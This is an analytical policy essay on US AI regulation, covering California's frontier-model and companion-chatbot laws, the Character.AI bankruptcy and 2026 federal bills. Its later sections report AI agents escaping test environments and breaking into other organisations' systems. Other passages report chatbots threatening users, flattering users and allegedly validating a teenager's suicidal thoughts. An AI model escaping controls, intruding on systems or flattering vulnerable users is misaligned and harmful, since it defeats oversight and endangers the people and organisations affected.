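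The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm opposed SB 1047, had applied Kuran and Sunstein's idea to politics in general. In *Availability Cascades*, he writes that politicians, activists and the news media all exist to start and spread cascades. He includes start-up founders among the availability entrepreneurs and cheerfully admits to trying to start a cascade about cascades. The essay does not discuss AI, but his warning that a cascade's size doesn't show how important its topic is applies as much to fear of a bill as to fear of AI.

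### Checking the claims against the text

Supporters of SB 1047 say that its opponents spread vivid falsehoods of their own. The best known was that developers could go to jail. In June 2024, the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers might go to jail merely for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software.

This was not true of the bill that reached Newsom, which let the attorney general sue developers but did not make violations a crime. The claim had some basis in earlier drafts, which required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have counted. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024.

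Opponents also described the shutdown duty as a threat to open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. That duty covered only models and copies that the developer still controlled. But open developers did have reason to worry about another duty, which opponents cited less often. They had to take reasonable care to prevent many modified copies from causing critical harm, which is difficult once strangers can retrain the model.

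The bill would have made a company that built on someone else's model responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the extra training, so the fear that the bill would crush small start-ups had even less basis. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped publishing open models.

Some supporters made the bill sound milder than it was. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it, while acknowledging some further requirements. Those included the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which could have cost a developer the most.

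### How much proof should a law need?

Newsom's demand for evidence was part of a wider dispute. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and several colleagues had urged a veto partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Seventeen academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

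Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past success can also mislead; the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

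Their main historical example is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", but legislators already had such evidence, because the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer. The case shows that an industry can keep demanding proof after the proof has arrived. It is less useful for deciding what to do when the evidence is thin, as it was for AI catastrophes in 2024. The more useful parallel is that tobacco companies hid what they knew, which is a reason to make AI companies disclose their findings.

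Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require risk assessments and incident reports immediately, because they produce more evidence. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule.

Casper and colleagues think process rules cost so little that it does negligible harm if a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a reason for more caution, because the yearly tests of internal controls it requires are also a process rule, and they are expensive. The argument is strongest for duties that fall on rich companies and mostly require them to write down what they already do.

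### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to head a group on regulating frontier models: Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The group published its report in June 2025.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the report at length. The report recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, using the tobacco industry's secrecy as its example. It proposed a reporting system that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It also recommended that policymakers be able to change any threshold quickly, and to replace the metric behind it if that metric stopped working.

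These recommendations closely resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted. People on both sides of SB 1047 could therefore agree on disclosure, even though they still disagreed about how much evidence would justify a ban.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to developers that have trained such a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

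These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They choose what the framework contains, but they must follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. In addition, they must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, which SB 1047 did not require.

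| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Over 10^26 calculations |
| Safety plan | Had to reflect reasonable care | Kept, but the company sets its own standards |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Dropped |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
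| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Checks on customers of large computing centres | Yes | Dropped |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, every year | The legislature, after yearly advice |
| Plan for a public computing centre | Yes | Kept |

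Earlier versions of SB 53 included audits starting in 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, but legislators removed both late in the process to answer opponents' objections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, but some trade groups still opposed it.

Late changes also narrowed SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, considers that protection largely illusory, which slightly overstates the problem. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation of SB 53 is still protected by California's general whistleblower law, but one who reports a grave danger that breaks no rule is not. That situation is more likely because SB 53 sets few binding safety standards.

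### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The law is stricter than SB 53 in places, with incident reports due within 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and it creates an office to oversee developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a law that also combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

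The spread of such laws is a sign of political strength. Companies can follow similar rules in several states at little extra cost, so they have less reason to fight each one. However, a federal law could still displace all the state laws.

### The first real incidents

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That month, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law's wording with one set of ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It was too early to assess the law's results.

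The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer were a harder test of SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener called the narrower law a mistake.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" shows how this could happen. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can easily fall outside all four.

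SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The OpenAI hack might well have qualified if the model was large enough for the bill to cover. Early versions of SB 53 were also broader, but legislators later limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. That change excluded many near misses, which aviation regulators collect to prevent crashes.

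The incidents alarmed the public, and Newsom changed course. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced his office's next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. Asking agencies to prepare rules takes longer than imposing rules immediately, and it gives the agencies time to compare options. But they are now doing this work under pressure, when they could have done it calmly after the veto.

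*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI rules well beyond the state. Direct evidence of how the law is working is still scarce, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027.

### Frontier models below the threshold

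Legislators set a threshold of 10^26 calculations to single out the most advanced models. Many lawyers expected it to cover more companies over time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that cheaper computing and growing investment could bring more models above the threshold.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 appear to fall outside SB 53's definition, however capable they are. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of that year's models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 calculations, the law's threshold. SB 53 counts both a model's initial training and any later reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Anthropic's figure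 includes this later training too, according to an employee's clarification cited by forum users in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Anthropic itself probably remains covered, because a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. Forum user Vladimir Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, exceeded that threshold. But the duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply model by model, so publishing the same information about its smaller models is voluntary, and Anthropic can stop at any time.

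Better training methods can bring capable models below California's threshold. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 calculations to train, and that methods developed since then need about a third as many for the same result. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26, which is right at the threshold. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25, still above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

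Newsom had warned in his veto message that smaller models might become as dangerous as large ones, and the Assembly's analysis of SB 53 made a similar point about efficiency. Yet SB 53 made the threshold harder to update. SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise it every year. SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but the final version only has the Department of Technology advise the legislature.

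SB 1047 would have had its own problem, because the agency could not have lowered the bill's $100 million cost requirement. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 calculations would then cost about $139 million, and training one with half as many would cost about $69 million. The bill would not have covered the cheaper model, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

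Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules by arguing that mistakes usually result in some extra paperwork. This argument addresses thresholds that catch too many models. When a threshold catches too few, the government loses the information the rule was meant to produce, and may not notice.

SB 53 already contains a partial solution. Its whistleblower chapter applies to every general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including those below the threshold. An earlier version of the bill applied other duties to these smaller models too, until legislators excluded them in 2025. Restoring that broader scope would cover most of Anthropic's models without a new technical measure, though it would still not cover a company that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

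The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53, has already introduced another AI safety bill, described in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The legislature will have to vote to change the definition of a frontier model, which would also give companies a chance to lobby to weaken the rest of the law.

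## Companion chatbots and the deaths of teenage users

California's laws on companion chatbots followed the deaths of teenage users, whereas its bills on frontier models dealt with disasters that had not yet happened. A companion chatbot is an AI system that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. Some apps, such as Character.AI, offer invented characters as friends or romantic partners. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way.

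### From a lawsuit to a law in a year

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families followed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts for months, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

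| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI |
| December 2024 | A Texas family sues Character.AI over alleged encouragement of self-harm |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets Garcia's case proceed; New York enacts a law on companion chatbots |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children; parents testify in the Senate |
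| October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes Assembly Bill (AB) 1064 |

Garcia campaigned for SB 243 and testified at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author. This made her an availability entrepreneur, a term that applies whether or not she was right. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final votes on the bill of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate.

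### What SB 243 requires

The law took effect in January 2026. Its text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has five main parts.

1. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
2. They must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
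3. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content.
4. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use.
5. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The third part gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. The fourth part will produce less information than legislators first planned. An earlier version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, required outside audits and a count of how often chatbots themselves brought up suicide, which would have worked like a record of near misses. The number of referrals is harder to interpret, because it can rise when more users are in distress or when a company gets better at noticing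 distress.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, and putting a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of facts or safety (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025).

Newsom supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely. Industry groups gave the example of healthy-eating tips, which could harm a child who had not told the chatbot about an eating disorder. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Lobbying may well have mattered, but the objection to the bill's wording was sound. If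 one conversation in a million produced a dangerous reply, and teenagers had ten million conversations a day, there would be ten such replies daily. Harm at that rate is foreseeable, so excluding minors altogether might have been the safest way to comply.

### Adam's Law and other new rules

Newsom promised a new bill for 2026. Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its loopholes and to OpenAI's role. Legislators then built on the measure's framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 1119* (2026). Newsom signed the resulting bill, named Adam's Law after Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

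The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new chatbot that minors can use, companies must assess its risks to children and reduce them. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. This standard is more workable than AB 1064's test because a company that takes reasonable measures does not break the law if one reply goes wrong. By default, a minor can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

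Under the final text, when a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents, which omits the crisis-line option. An earlier version required companies to tell linked parents within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk.

Legislators also weakened the audit requirement. The June version required an audit every year, but the final law requires one every two years, with the first due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. This saves start-ups money, but it also exempts many specialised companion apps, probably including Character.AI, whose chatbots prompted the first lawsuits.

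Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most new duties start on 1 July. The text does not delay the repeal of SB 243's protections for known minors, so break reminders and the duty to prevent sexual content seem to lapse for six months. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

Other states have acted too. Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to estimate users' ages, and New York's legislature passed a bill that builds on AB 1064. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for minors. President Trump's order against state AI laws makes an exception for child safety, which gives state laws of this kind some political protection.

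### What the lawsuits can show

Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and whether its safeguards worked. If a chatbot keeps discussing suicide with a child who has described a plan, the company has a fault to fix, whatever caused the death. But logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager may confide in a chatbot because of an existing crisis, which the conversations may then ease or worsen.

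The courts have not resolved the question either. Complaints present one side's case, and Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits, including Garcia's, in January 2026, before a jury could weigh the evidence. The Assembly committee's analysis lists eight other cases involving teenagers and young adults, four of them suicides. Such a list contains only cases where somebody found a connection to a chatbot, and leaves out people a chatbot helped and deaths after which nobody checked the logs.

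### Why the numbers need a base rate

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, called Raine's death "a warning" and "not an edge case" in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). To tell whether chatbots are adding to suicides, researchers need to know how many users would die by suicide anyway.

According to the committee's analysis, 24% of teenagers use companion chatbots at least weekly. About 2,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide in 2021. If the same number die in a year and chatbots make no difference, about 480 of them will be weekly users. A handful of lawsuits is therefore consistent both with chatbots causing no extra deaths on balance and with their causing dozens that nobody has noticed.

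Company figures have the same limitation. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This shows how many people a better response could reach, but not that ChatGPT made them suicidal. In US government surveys, about 1.5% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them were at risk for five weeks of the year, about 0.14% of adults would be at risk in any given week, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

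That match proves little, because the five weeks are a guess, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people at risk never mention it to a chatbot. A fair test would compare chatbot users with similar non-users, or follow the same people before and after they start using chatbots.

### Experiments on benefit and harm

The best experiments measure milder outcomes than suicide, and their results are mixed. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use a therapy chatbot called Therabot or to wait. After four weeks the users had improved more than the waiting group, and depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. But clinicians had helped to design Therabot, and staff monitored the conversations for danger, so the result is weak evidence of how an app that plays a teenager's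 girlfriend would affect its users.

Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) studied 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

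There is stronger evidence that chatbots flatter people. In a 2026 study that the committee's analysis summarises, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. A chatbot could therefore plausibly reinforce a suicidal teenager's despair, although the experiment did not test that.

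An experiment on suicide itself would be unethical and probably too small to be useful. At the 2021 rate, about nine in a group of 100,000 teenagers would die by suicide in a year. Researchers will have to rely on large sets of health records, or on sudden changes such as Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to end open-ended chats for minors.

### A corrected neglect, with some excess

The campaign for these laws looked like an availability cascade. The public repeatedly heard a few terrible stories, and few legislators wanted to vote against bereaved parents. But companies had offered humanlike companions to millions of teenagers without reliable age checks or tested crisis protocols, and almost no law dealt with the risk. The campaign mostly corrected this neglect.

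SB 243's core duties are easy to defend even if chatbots cause few deaths. If better crisis referrals prevented 1% of the 480 deaths in the earlier example, they would save about five lives a year. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the referrals would be worth a nationwide cost of up to about $50 million a year.

Adam's Law is harder to judge. TechNet, an industry group, objected that legislators had no record of how SB 243 was working, since its first reports are not due until July 2027. That is a good argument against fixed time limits, which little evidence supports, but a weaker one against rules on sexual conversations or encouragement of self-harm, because the logs had already shown those failures. So far the laws look like a justified response with a few poorly supported additions, and AB 1064 would have been a clearer case of overreaction.

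### Privacy, and teenagers with nobody else

Age checks can force adults to identify themselves to talk to a chatbot. California's system reduces this problem for apps. A phone's operating system asks for an age when someone sets up an account, then tells the app only which of four age groups the user is in. In a web browser, companies may have to rely on face scans, identity documents or more private cryptographic methods. They can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections for children, but then adults also face a two-hour limit.

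Restrictions on chatbots may also deprive some teenagers of help. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. These self-reports don't show that the advice improved anyone's mental health, but a teenager with abusive parents or no affordable therapist may have few alternatives. A strict time limit could end a conversation in the middle of a crisis.

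The law partly addresses this objection. Companies need not alert a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, and chatbots can still give advice about abuse and bullying. But the time limits have no explicit exception for a crisis, and a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's cannot get them lifted. Letting crisis support continue past the limit would be a simple improvement.

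### Free speech and the courts

The hardest legal challenge to the laws will probably concern free speech. In Garcia's case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but the case settled before a higher court could rule. Sunstein argues that an AI system has no speech rights, although restricting it may violate people's rights.

Rulings on social media laws give the best guide so far, and they conflict. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16 (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). In June a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but kept a dashboard for parents (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). That same month an appeals court ruled in favor of Ohio's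 law on minors. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis attribute the Ohio decision to moral panic.

The time limits in Adam's Law therefore look more vulnerable than its crisis protocols or parental controls. If a court strikes down the time limits, the rest of the law can survive because the law makes its provisions severable.

### What companies changed

Several companies acted before SB 243 took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, a week after the Raine lawsuit. Meta announced parental controls in October. Later that month, Character.AI said it would stop minors from having open-ended chats. Lawsuits and publicity probably caused much of this, and the prospect of regulation may have contributed. The laws can still make these changes harder to reverse once attention fades. Companies have not yet had to file any reports, so nobody can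 say how well they comply with SB 243.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Dupré (2026) later reported in Futurism that the company had large legal fees but had also long spent more on running its chatbots than it earned. The lawsuits may therefore have hastened the failure of an already weak business.

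The sale created a new danger for the teenagers whom the lawsuits were meant to protect. The company held data from about 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The opening bid of $10 million put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The judge made the company reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

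Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer will keep the service running but will not receive minors' accounts or the associated data, according to the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

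Excluding those accounts protects only the minors the company can identify, so a child who claimed to be an adult may still be at risk. It also doesn't show what data the company used to train the models it is selling. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew what that data was. Adam's Law will ban chatbot companies from selling children's personal information, but not until July 2027.

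## Proposals in Washington after the AI incidents of 2026

States passed laws on chatbots and frontier models in 2025, and the federal government spent much of the year trying to stop them. Attitudes in Washington changed in 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to a powerful new model and AI agents broke out of test environments. Between June and November, members of Congress worked on at least four plans for regulating frontier AI. None had become law by late November, but the sponsors have published enough detail to show how some of them could go wrong.

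### Washington's position in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

Republicans in Congress then tried to restrain the states through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that moratorium. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Both measures would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules, which probably made the measures harder to defend.

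On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states, and called for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws but not child-safety laws. A president cannot override state law by executive order, so those laws remained on the books.

### A restricted model, escaped agents and a resignation

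In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

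*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in Washington after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. In early June, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. One incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

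The escapes are the best evidence of the three, because they showed that real controls had failed. Epoch AI's review partly confirmed Anthropic's concern about Mythos. Coxon had inside knowledge, but a prediction of extinction is much harder to check than a break-in.

On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups sent senators a letter citing several of the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons for binding federal standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, published the letter (ARI, 2026). In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, the coalition was acting as an availability entrepreneur, though its main example was real.

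### The June draft

Before the July escape that alarmed Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day.

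The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that would have run the scheme. The centre's budget was $15 million.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models, but could still have regulated how people use them. The draft would have displaced California's requirement that developers summarise their training data, without imposing an equivalent federal duty on smaller developers. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call points out that the text did not distinguish this from preemption.

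The preemption would have expired after three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that this was meant to force Congress to stay engaged. The sunset clause was unusual because the preemption would have lapsed while the federal safety duties continued. Companies that wanted a single national standard would have had to persuade Congress to renew the preemption. But Congress can renew an expiring provision out of habit, as it did with surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act.

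The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but expected it to do more harm than good unless the sponsors changed the preemption clause.

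### A narrower bill in July

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would preempt only state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors. Trahan's office says the campaign group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because of this change.

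The sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so this narrower preemption would be permanent. According to their summary, the preemption targets the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the federal rules later proved too weak, states could not adopt stricter ones on the three preempted subjects without a new act of Congress.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the figure California uses, and sorts their developers into three tiers.

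| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish risk information about new models; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed private verifier |

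The revenue test makes more sense for sparing small companies from paperwork than for finding dangerous models. A laboratory that spent billions but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, no matter how dangerous its research was.

Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, linked the bill to an incident "just this week" in which, she said, an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Another sponsor called the situation a "four-alarm fire". Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

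The sponsors had published most of the bill's main ideas seven weeks earlier and revised them after criticism. As with WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the news explains the bill's urgency better than its contents.

Other proposals in the 2026 debate are even older. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed compulsory federal testing in September 2025, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan includes a duty of care for AI developers, according to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. This partly fits Romano's claim that legislators in a crisis reach for ready-made proposals. Reusing old proposals is less damaging here because these address testing and developers' carelessness, which the escapes made more pressing.

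### Would the bill have covered the escapes?

The FRONTIER Act would cover this kind of incident better than California's SB 53 does, because losing control of a frontier model would by itself require a report. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, notes that three of the four categories of reportable incident require no harm, and that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in July.

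The public would learn much less than the government. The Commerce Department would publish a list of large developers, but the only incident report the bill requires is a yearly one to Congress and the president, with anonymised totals of the incidents the department had reviewed. Houchin said that an escape like July's should not "stay behind closed doors", yet the totals would not identify the company involved or what it had lost control of.

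The compute threshold could also exclude many incidents. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, so losing control of one of them would not count. The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold but not lower it, although more efficient training may make a lower one necessary.

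### Who would check the companies?

The largest developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as Enron paid Arthur Andersen. To guard against a similar failure, the bill would have the Under Secretary license verifiers, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. Congress's audit office, the GAO, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

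Other provisions weaken these protections. A licensed verifier would be liable for a catastrophe only if a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so carelessness would not be enough. A developer could also look for the most lenient licensed verifier. Having the government assign verifiers would reduce that risk while still using private experts.

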